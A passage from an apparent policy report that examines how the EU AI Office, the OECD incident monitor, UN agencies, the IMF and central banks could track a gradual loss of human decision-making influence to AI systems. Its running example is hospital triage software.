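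An alert could deal with one part of this. If the model goes offline, emergency departments in nine countries will struggle at once. The same could happen if an update made it rank chest pain as less urgent. That is a concrete risk at EU level, and the panel can identify the model and its provider. The Office could demand records of past outages, test how updates change the rankings, and ask the provider to keep the old version available for six months after each update. The provider might still object that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because an ordinary model could rank patients equally well.

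The alert would not reveal the change in who decides. An evaluation would show that the model performs well. The hospitals would have no serious incident to report, because the Act reserves that term for events such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the software has caused neither. The hospitals and their software suppliers would have records of the fall from 12% to 1%, part of which might only reflect better software, but Articles 91 and 92 apply to the provider of the model.

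The result would also depend on how many models the hospitals used. If they split equally among four models, a single outage would affect 50 hospitals instead of 200, and the case for an alert would be weaker even though the nurses would have no more influence than before.

The Office's remedies would not help much either. If the provider withdrew the model, the hospitals would have too few people able to do its work. They would need to train nurses and hold regular drills without the software, but Article 93 applies only to the provider. The Office can supervise an organisation that merely uses AI only when that organisation belongs to the same corporate group as the AI's supplier, which a hospital almost never does.

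National regulators would come closer to monitoring human influence. The Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, so suppliers must design the software for human oversight and hospitals must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Software already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Regulators would also check only whether a hospital had assigned someone to oversee the software, and a nurse who approves every ranking could satisfy that rule.

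From December 2027, public hospitals must also assess how such software affects fundamental rights before they first use it, and send the results to their national regulator. Two hundred of these assessments could show how widely hospitals rely on one model, if someone combined them. The AI Office is writing the assessment template and accepting comments on its draft until 15 January 2027. The Office could use the template to ask each hospital which model its software runs on, and whether its staff could rank patients for a month without it.

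## The OECD's AI observatory and incident monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot demand a company's records, but its work on AI covers far more countries. In 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A year later the OECD opened the AI Policy Observatory, known as OECD.AI, to help governments put the principles into practice. The observatory also publishes a daily count of AI incidents around the world.

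### What member governments control

In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments founded in 2020. The merged partnership kept the GPAI name. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the partnership's members are 46 countries and the European Union, and more than 500 experts advise it. OECD staff do the daily work. Most of its funding comes from the OECD's core budget, and members from outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year.

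Governments control the observatory's reports more tightly than its databases. Under the terms in GPAI (2024), members meet at least twice a year in a Plenary, which decides by consensus. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups attend without a vote. The Plenary approves the work programme and budget, and must approve each report before publication. For a database, staff only have to show members the proposal, take their comments before launch and keep them informed afterwards. A single government could therefore hold up a report on how much influence its citizens had lost, but it has no formal say over individual incidents in the daily count.

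Governments mostly supply information about their own policies. Officials called national contact points, together with OECD analysts, submit entries to a database that covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. The entries show what governments have announced, but a country could list a strategy on human oversight while its benefits office rejected claims automatically. The observatory depends on outside organisations for other data. The OECD's *Partners* lists LinkedIn, GitHub and the publisher Elsevier among the observatory's sources, along with the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, which provides live metrics.

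### From 150,000 articles to an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

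An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news for both incidents and hazards, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps.

All the articles come from one supplier, Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 a day. Its software groups articles about the same news story into an "event" and tags each event with subjects such as facial recognition. The monitor takes the events with AI tags, about 1,000 a day.

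A small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o mini, then reads a summary of each event and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm.

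Another model, o3-mini, reads up to three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country. It then writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The process runs every day on events one to four days old.

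The OECD does not verify the articles, and they are sometimes sorted incorrectly. On 12 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries about suspected cheating with smart glasses in the same South Korean exam for tax accountants. Articles that appear after the four-day window are likely to become new events, which may be why an entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns a copyright settlement that the AI company Anthropic agreed to in 2025. But each entry includes the model's reasons for its label, so readers can see why it was included.

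Using one company's models to sort the news is also a risk for a monitor that has to be independent of AI companies. On 2 December the monitor recorded a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company, against OpenAI, and OpenAI's model classified it as an incident. This classification shows no sign of favouritism, but the OECD could guard against favouritism by having people, or another company's models, check a sample of the classifications.

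Replacing the models could cause a series break. The OECD replaced older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024, and it has been relabelling the earlier entries to match, which is possible because newspaper articles can be reread. The Census Bureau could not do the same when it reworded its AI question, because it could not go back and ask firms a new question about 2024.

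### More incidents, but no larger share of AI news

The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records a day, about 10 and about 30. The higher figure fits the running total better. That total rose from 19,011 on 13 November 2026 to 19,565 on 3 December, or about 28 a day.

In January 2026 the monitor's developers said at AAAI, an AI research conference, that the number of reported incidents was rising but that their share of all AI events in the news was stable. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has since described the share as falling. A stable or falling share is compatible with growing harm. If AI events doubled from 500 to 1,000 a day and incidents doubled from 15 to 30, the share would stay at 3%. The share would fall if companies announced more products. Measuring how often AI causes harm would require dividing incidents by the amount of AI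 in use, which the monitor does not measure.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds three patterns in the themes' share of coverage: increasing, intermittent and declining. A theme's share can fall just because coverage of another theme has grown. Suppose 20 of 100 stories are about privacy and 10 are about child safety. If child safety stories rise to 60 and the other numbers stay the same, privacy falls from 20% to 13% of coverage.

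### Which incidents reach the news

The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that media reports probably cover only a small subset of incidents, and that many others never become public. The subset is unlikely to be representative. On 1 December 2026 the monitor recorded a fake photograph of two South Korean actors on a date and another of an Egyptian actress in poor health. Both may have caused distress, but the press would rarely report similar images of unknown people. The press is also more likely to report a first wrongful arrest based on facial recognition than a fiftieth, so declining coverage can mean that a harm has become common.

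More worryingly, the count depends on press freedom. If reporters in one country can investigate police software and reporters in another would go to prison for it, the first country will appear to have more incidents. The monitor covers countries without a free press, but often through stories that interest foreign media. For instance, two of its entries for China in late 2026 were about Chinese companies getting around American restrictions on chips, and neither described harm to anyone in China.

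Language could also distort the figures. The monitor picks up stories from Greece, Poland and South Korea as well as from the English-speaking press, but it includes an incident only if Event Registry follows a local outlet and its software identifies the story as being about AI. A country will look safer than it is if either is less likely there, as may be the case where the local language has few large news sites.

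The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that anyone can submit to its incident monitor, which would fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, already accepts submissions and has people review them.

### Why a gradual loss would rarely count

Event Registry would not detect the change in the 200 hospitals whose nurses gradually stop correcting an AI's ranking of emergency patients, because nothing happens on any one day that a newspaper would report.

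If a journalist wrote about it anyway, GPT-4o would probably label the story unrelated, or at most a hazard, because patients were doing better, the infrastructure was working and the hospitals had broken no law. A lawyer could still argue that losing the ability to rank patients harms a community. If the software then failed for a day and a patient died, the monitor would record one incident, just as it would if the hospital had installed the software a week earlier and its nurses still knew how to rank patients.

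The incident count could even fall in the places where people are losing influence. As AI improves, it should fail less often, and people will have more reason to stop checking it.

The hazard category is broader, but many of its entries only record what someone said. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI could displace workers and widen inequality, and the monitor logged his warning as a hazard. It also logged Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Speeches about gradual disempowerment might therefore raise the number of hazards even when nobody had lost any influence.

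Some entries touch on human influence, usually because a loss of judgement has led to an injury or a lawsuit. In one, a British watchdog found that police officers often treat facial recognition matches as conclusive, creating a risk of wrongful arrests. In another, American parents sued Google, alleging that its AI tools in schools erode children's critical thinking. These cases are useful evidence of how people come to defer to AI, but the number recorded depends on how many go wrong or reach a court.

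### A common form for reporting incidents

In February 2025 the OECD published a standard form for reporting AI incidents, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). It has 29 criteria, selected from 88 in four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 were kept to fill gaps. Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The framework is meant to complement national rules and does not oblige any country to collect reports.

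The form suits an incident with a victim and a date. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* tells of a woman who paid €830,000 to someone who used fake videos and images to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. Her case is easy to enter, and the triage software is not:

| Criterion | Mandatory? | Fake Brad Pitt | Triage software |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI was involved | Yes | Intentional misuse | Overreliance |
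| Severity | Yes | Incident | Hazard at most |
| Type of harm | Yes | Economic, psychological | None so far |
| Date of first occurrence | No | First fake message | No single date |
| Amount of harm | No | €830,000 | None |
| Breadth of deployment | No | Unknown | Widespread |
| Highest level of autonomy | No | Human support | Human in the loop |

The first row is less helpful than it looks because the form puts overreliance and intentional misuse in one category. A nurse who trusts software too much would be recorded the same way as a criminal who uses it to deceive people. Splitting the category would be easy and would give a monitor its first comparable count of overreliance, though only of cases that caused or threatened harm.

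Breadth of deployment and level of autonomy could be more useful for tracking human influence. Both come from the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, which applies whether or not a system has hurt anyone. A government could use the same scales in a register of all the AI systems it runs. The register would then record any shift in decision-making from people to AI, as systems spread from pilot projects to whole sectors and went from supporting people to acting without them, even if no incident had occurred.

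The autonomy scale would need work first. The monitor already applies it to news stories, and it gave the police facial recognition system the lowest level, "no-action autonomy", because formally the software only supports an officer. But the watchdog complained that officers often deferred to the match. The monitor gave the highest level, in which no human is in the loop, to both an Israeli cruise missile and the glasses that students allegedly used to cheat. A scale for human influence would have to record what people do with a recommendation as well as what the software is permitted to do.

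### Company reports and capability indicators

The OECD also collects reports directly from companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records that the group then asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. The resulting reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

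Participation is voluntary and modest. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that writing the reports was useful to companies, both internally and in their dealings with others. They also describe the framework as broadly flexible, which probably makes joining easier but comparing companies' answers harder.

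In June 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version with simpler forms to attract smaller firms, and invited organisations to update their reports every year. It has since begun to publish results, including *Governing agentic AI*, an article on how organisations govern AI agents.

This channel could be useful to a monitor because it is also open to organisations that deploy AI. A bank could report how many loan decisions its agents made, how many of those staff reviewed and how many they changed. If the bank answered the same questions every year, its reports would form a record of human influence over time, which neither news stories nor adoption surveys provide. But participation is voluntary, so a bank whose staff had stopped reviewing decisions could decline to take part, and the OECD has a reason to avoid questions that organisations would find uncomfortable.

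The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in a beta version, are designed to assess and compare advances in AI. They could help a monitor decide what to look at next. If AI became able to negotiate contracts, for example, statistical offices could start asking firms who negotiates theirs before most firms had changed how they do it. The indicators can't show whether people have lost influence, because a firm may keep people in charge of work that AI could do, or hand decisions to software that makes them badly.

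### Shared definitions without data powers

The OECD's main strength is getting governments to agree on what they are measuring. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. A shared definition of a human decision would make it harder for a minister to choose one that makes the government look good. Governments also care how they compare with their neighbours. When the OECD's first PISA tests of 15-year-olds showed in 2001 that German pupils were below average, Germany began reforming its schools, although no law required it to.

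PISA had that effect because pupils in every country took the same test. The incident monitor has no such common measure because it relies on what newspapers report. The OECD could come closer to one by agreeing on a few questions about who makes particular decisions, such as rejecting a job applicant, and asking national statistical offices to put them to firms. Some of those offices can compel firms to answer, which the OECD cannot do.

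The OECD's members would first have to agree, and many of them want more AI. Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general, welcomed the new company reports partly because they would "contribute to the adoption of AI across industries" (OECD, 2026). The United States, whose president has forbidden his own agencies to write "AI", would also need to accept the wording. Members also provide most of the OECD's budget, with contributions based partly on the size of their economies. No member has to respond to the incident monitor's findings, and the OECD does not treat them as its official view.

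China does not belong to the partnership, and Senegal is its only African member. A country can join only if it commits to the values in the OECD's recommendation on AI and all existing members agree. The news monitor can cover non-member countries without their consent, but a common survey would need their statistical offices to take part. Several UN bodies have a much wider membership.

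## Indicators and assessments from the IMF, the ILO, the World Bank and the United Nations

Almost every country belongs to the United Nations (UN) and to three related agencies: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble; the World Bank, which finances development; and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards. Their AI indicators mostly measure how ready a country is to use AI, or how much of its work AI could do. A UN panel of scientists reviews the research on AI, and the IMF examines most of its members' economies every year.

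### Readiness for AI

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies from 0 to 1, as Melina (2024) explained in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*. It combines four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from eight institutions, according to the IMF's method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, and include both official statistics and surveys of perceptions. The scores are for 2023. Singapore has 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77, China 0.63 and India 0.49, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*.

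Averaging the four areas can hide a low score for regulation, the area that bears most on human influence. A country with 0.7 for infrastructure, skills and innovation but 0.3 for regulation would get 0.60, the same as a country with 0.6 in all four. Welfare offices in the first country might use excellent software whose decisions citizens cannot appeal. The index also assesses labour market flexibility, according to the trade site DigiconAsia, which may raise a country's score while reducing workers' influence. Firms that can easily dismiss staff can adopt AI sooner, but their staff then have less leverage over how the firms adopt it.

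Denmark has one of the highest scores and, as one would expect, the EU's highest rate of AI use by firms. The index could help a monitor decide which countries to examine first, but it can't show who makes the decisions once AI is in use.

The World Bank tracks what countries need before they can use AI, which its *Digital Progress and Trends Report* groups into connectivity, compute (chips and data centres), context (local data and content) and competency (digital skills). The 2025 edition, *Strengthening AI Foundations*, also covers use, and found that over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries. The Bank's newest assessment, the *World Development Report 2026*, is entirely about AI, and its main policy advice also includes building the foundations for adoption. More than two-thirds of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack dependable internet access, according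 to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*.

These are sensible priorities for a development bank, since a school without electricity can't benefit from AI. But people can lose influence to systems in other countries. If a lender in Nairobi moved its credit decisions to a model run in California, Kenya's connectivity and skills could improve while fewer people in Kenya decided who got a loan.

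### How the ILO would score a loan officer

The ILO measures exposure, meaning how much of a job's work generative AI could do. The latest version of its index, in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), starts from a Polish classification that divides occupations into nearly 30,000 tasks. Workers rated how far AI could automate a sample of the tasks, and experts checked the ratings. Harrington, in *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, counts more than 50,000 human assessments. AI models then extended the ratings to other tasks and evened out differences between the raters, according to *ILO Working Paper*, a summary by the European University Institute.

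Each task gets a score from 0 to 1, and the index classifies each occupation by the average of its task scores and how much they vary. Jobs whose tasks nearly all score high go into Gradient 4, the most exposed group. Jobs with a mix of high-scoring and low-scoring tasks go into Gradients 1 to 3, because AI would probably change them more than replace them. The rest have minimal exposure or none.

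A bank's loan officer can serve as an example. The tasks below are typical of the job, but the scores are invented:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Interview applicants | 0.40 |
| Check applicants' finances | 0.65 |
| Approve or reject loans within set limits | 0.50 |
| Keep payment records | 0.70 |
| Write to borrowers who are behind | 0.75 |

The scores average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.13. This high average and low variation would probably put loan officers in one of the upper gradients. The ILO then counts how many people do each job. In a country with 10 million workers, 40,000 loan officers would add 0.4% of the workforce to that gradient.

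About 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% are in the highest exposure gradient, according to *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025). Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* reports that the exposed share is 11% of employment in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones, because rich countries have more clerks and fewer farm workers. The figures rely on ratings that workers and experts gave before May 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the true figures are probably higher now.

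Like the adoption surveys, the index cannot distinguish a bank that uses AI to write letters from one that lets AI refuse loans. Loan officers at both banks would score 0.60, as would those at a bank with no AI, because the index rates what AI could do in the job. It also gives approving a loan the same weight as writing a letter, though only the approval determines whether a family can buy a house.

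A monitor could still use the list of tasks. It could pick out the tasks that are decisions, such as approving a loan or rejecting a job applicant, and ask statistical offices to find out who performs them. Many of these offices already classify jobs by the ILO's international standard, so their results would be comparable.

### What people report about their own influence

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) comes closer to measuring human influence because it asks people about AI directly. Its *Human Development Report 2025* has a chapter on how AI can "enhance or subvert human agency". The report also draws on a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, which together have 63% of the world's population, according to the UNDP's *AI and Human Development* (2025). About 20% of respondents already used AI. Half thought their jobs could be automated, and six in ten expected AI to have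 a positive effect on their employment, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*.

These answers are mostly about use and expectations. A worker can be optimistic about AI and still have no say in how her employer uses it. UNDP could also ask about experience, for example: *The last time an employer, a bank or a public office turned you down, could you get a person to reconsider?* People could answer without knowing whether AI had been involved, which even firms often don't know. But UNDP would need a larger sample. If 300 of a country's 1,000 respondents had been turned down in the past year, a result of 40% would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so UNDP could detect only a large change from one survey to the next.

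The official UN indicator 16.7.2, part of the Sustainable Development Goals and overseen by UNDP, already concerns people's influence, though it has nothing to do with AI. It is the share of people who believe that decision-making is inclusive and responsive. Its survey asks how much the political system lets people like the respondent have a say in what the government does. Countries that asked this before their ministries began using AI have the kind of pre-AI baseline that Kulveit and colleagues found to be missing.

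However, the indicator measures what people believe about their influence, so the score can change when their influence does not. A chatbot that answered every complaint quickly and politely could raise it even if no complaint changed a decision, and a newspaper exposé could lower it. Many countries have also supplied no data, and the goals run only until 2030.

### Two scientific assessments

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that assessment, produced with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the countries listed include China but not the United States. The writers had full discretion over the content, and by design they make no specific policy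 recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, so the report relies on an organisation that British ministers can redirect.

The report has a section on risks to human autonomy, and its writing group includes Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*. But the section mainly covers questions about individuals, such as whether relying on AI weakens their critical thinking. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities", leaving broader effects to bodies such as the UN's new panel. Britain's AI Security Institute limited the scope of its trends report in a similar way.

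In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, with 40 members serving three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs. Its remit excludes military AI, so it could not report on whether people still choose targets in war.

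The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups that lasts up to two days. The panel presents its report there, and the meeting's two chairs write a summary.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The panel published its first output, the *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), on 1 July, after about three months of work and more than 60 online meetings. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, which left governments little time to read the report. The next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

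In its preliminary report, the panel finds that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about when people should intervene and whether they can reverse a decision. It adds that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. It also warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. This last warning is about countries' influence over AI, rather than people's influence over a hospital or a ministry that AI runs.

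The panel acknowledges that existing evidence on human autonomy consists of snapshots, such as case studies and figures on how long people use a product, and does not capture the "cumulative trajectory". A monitor of gradual disempowerment would have to follow that trajectory. The panel cannot collect the missing data itself, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. Unless a statistical office or university measures who makes decisions, the panel can only report the same gap each year.

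Suitable research exists on a small scale. The panel cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But it measured how well doctors could still do the work alone, and a monitor could repeat that measurement in other professions.

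The panel is well protected from government influence in some respects. Its members may not take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its funding is less secure, because the resolution provides staff only "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions. These have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Some members come from the private sector, whereas the EU's scientific panel requires its experts to be independent of every AI provider.

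The two assessments are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU's panel. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN panel. Some overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

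### Whether to leave out recommendations

Avoiding recommendations helps an assessment gain acceptance from governments that disagree. Countries adopted the resolution on the UN panel without a vote, which would have been unlikely if the panel could tell them to restrict AI in hiring. Even so, the United States and Paraguay later voted against appointing the panel's members, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Avoiding recommendations also keeps a panel within its expertise. Scientists can find out whether nurses still correct the software that ranks their patients, but how often nurses *should* decide is partly a question of values, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

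A government can welcome such a report and do nothing, since the resolution doesn't require it to reply. UN News (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch not to wait, and said, "We can no longer say we did not know." The danger of inaction is greater for a slow loss of influence than for a cyberattack, because no emergency forces ministers to take a position. Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may act too late. Because the panel cannot recommend acting on incomplete evidence, that decision is left to governments, which are the most tempted to postpone it.

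In practice, parts of the preliminary report read much like recommendations. It calls the shift from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems the "most urgent governance shift required", and suggests a UN platform as one promising place for talks between governments and AI developers.

A panel can also give useful advice without prescribing policy by making the advice conditional. If research showed that monthly drills maintain skills better than written rules do, for example, the panel could report that drills are the better choice for a government that wants hospital staff to remain able to work without AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also avoids prescribing policy, does something similar when it describes what different temperature limits would require. The government would still choose the aim, but it could no longer claim that nobody knew how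 to achieve it.

A duty to respond doesn't require the panel to make recommendations either. The Assembly could ask every government to state at the Dialogue whether it accepts the panel's findings and what it has done about them. The harder problem is that a global finding doesn't identify any particular government. If the panel reported that public offices in many countries no longer check their software's decisions, each minister could assume that their own offices were not among them.

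### The IMF's consultations with each country

Under Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty, its economists visit each member country, usually once a year, to question ministers, central bankers and others. Their report to the IMF's executive board normally includes the government's own views. All 191 members are subject to this surveillance, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026). No other international procedure considered so far obtains answers so regularly from so many governments.

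The treaty also requires members to give the IMF the data it needs, but not in enough detail to reveal the affairs of individual people or companies. The IMF could therefore ask how much tax a government raises from wages, but not how a named bank decides on loans.

AI has begun to enter these consultations. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists AI among the subjects it is integrating into surveillance. In its 2026 report on Saudi Arabia, the IMF praised the kingdom as a world leader in adopting AI and expected economic growth to benefit, according to Ajel News' *IMF lauds Saudi Arabia’s global leadership in AI adoption* (2026). This is an ordinary judgement for economists, but the IMF treated the spread of AI through government as a success without establishing who now makes the government's decisions.

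IMF economists could also measure how far a state's revenue depends on its citizens' work, an indicator of human influence that suits their expertise. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, of which 55 billion comes from taxes on wages. Ten years later it still raises 100 billion, but only 30 billion comes from wages and much of the rest comes from the profits of AI companies. Its budget is as sound as before, so a conventional report would contain little criticism. Yet the state would now lose less revenue if it neglected its workers, which is the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The UN panel makes a related point when it warns of trouble for countries that rely on taxing labour, but it treats the problem as lost revenue.

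The consultations have weaknesses as a model. A commentary by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the IMF's analysis strong and candid but argues that it rarely gets the recognition it deserves. The IMF has made "traction", which includes influence on policy, a core aim of its current review of surveillance. Governments can also delay consultations, and the IMF (2026) publishes a list of members whose consultations are more than 18 months late. Argentina completed none between 2006 and 2016, a period that includes all the years when it falsified its inflation figures.

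The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, has accused the institution of straying from its core work into subjects such as climate and gender. It would probably make the same complaint if the IMF studied human influence over AI-run systems. The IMF could more easily defend studying taxes on wages, because government revenue is an accepted part of its work.

### Guterres's call for independent oversight

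On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

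This kind of oversight might give an international body its first way to check what companies report. But testing and incident reports are suited to dangerous models and sudden failures. The host, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. If "control" is meant as narrowly as in the EU's code of practice and the UN panel's brief on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, such an initiative would not cover a ministry that merely follows its software's recommendations.

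Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Guterres's deadline falls during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. They could use that review to ask the panel for a regular chapter on who makes decisions in AI-run systems, and to ask statistical offices for the data the chapter would need.

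## Central banks and financial stability boards

Financial authorities already monitor the whole financial system for weaknesses that no single firm can see. Suppose twenty banks each plan to sell government bonds if they run short of cash. Each plan is sound on its own, but if all twenty banks run short in the same week, there are too few buyers, the price of the bonds falls and every plan fails. Economists call such a threat to the whole system a systemic risk, though the EU AI Act uses the term differently. Gradual disempowerment has a similar structure. An employer that hands a decision to AI can judge whether its own decisions improve, but it can't see how many other employers have done the same.

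Unlike the UN's scientific panel, some of these authorities can also act on what they find. In Britain, they gained much of that power only after a crisis.

### Warnings before 2008

The Bank of England has published a regular review of financial stability since 1996. In 2006 it drew attention to how little investors were charging for risk, to household debt and to the growing importance of a few large, complex banks. The Bank could not make any bank change its practices, because Parliament had moved bank supervision to the Financial Services Authority in 1998. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, suffered a run in September 2007. A year later the government had to rescue much larger banks.

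In early 2009 Parliament gave the Bank of England a legal objective to protect financial stability, but few tools for doing so. That June its governor, Mervyn King, complained in a speech at the Mansion House that it was unclear how the Bank could meet that objective if it could only "issue sermons or organise burials".

King was right that the Bank lacked powers, but he understated its own share of the blame. Its April 2007 report listed many of the dangers but still judged the British financial system highly resilient, so a banker who read it had little reason to lend less. Requiring regulators to respond to the report would not have helped much, because it was mostly reassuring.

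Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee, a committee of the Bank of England, through the Financial Services Act 2012. The Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes the committee's main task as identifying, monitoring and acting against systemic risks. Subject to that, the committee supports the government's economic policy.

The committee can order the two main financial regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on large mortgages. It can also make comply-or-explain recommendations to them. In June 2014, for example, it recommended that they limit loans of at least 4.5 times a borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages, and the regulators put the limit into effect within months. The EU's European Systemic Risk Board also makes comply-or-explain recommendations.

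The British procedure works smoothly partly because the heads of both regulators sit on the committee, and one of the regulators is part of the Bank. The heads rarely receive a recommendation they have not already discussed. By contrast, a monitor of human influence would have to give its advice to ministers and companies that had no part in writing it.

The duty to comply or explain also covers only those two regulators. In 2018 the committee examined how pension funds' use of borrowing and derivatives could force them to sell assets quickly, but it could not have required the Pensions Regulator to respond. When government bond prices fell sharply in autumn 2022, the funds began selling, and the Bank had to buy about £19 billion of bonds to stop the sales from pushing prices down further.

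The Bank is well protected from the kinds of interference that statistical offices have suffered. Its governor serves a single eight-year term, and a levy on financial firms pays for its policy work, so ministers can't cut that budget in an annual vote.

### The Financial Stability Board's study of AI

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies, but its decisions are not binding. When South Africa held the G20 presidency, it asked the board how financial authorities could monitor AI. The board responded with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

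The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how financial firms use AI, most often through surveys, and most of these exercises were voluntary. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published any results. The board concluded that monitoring was still at an early stage.

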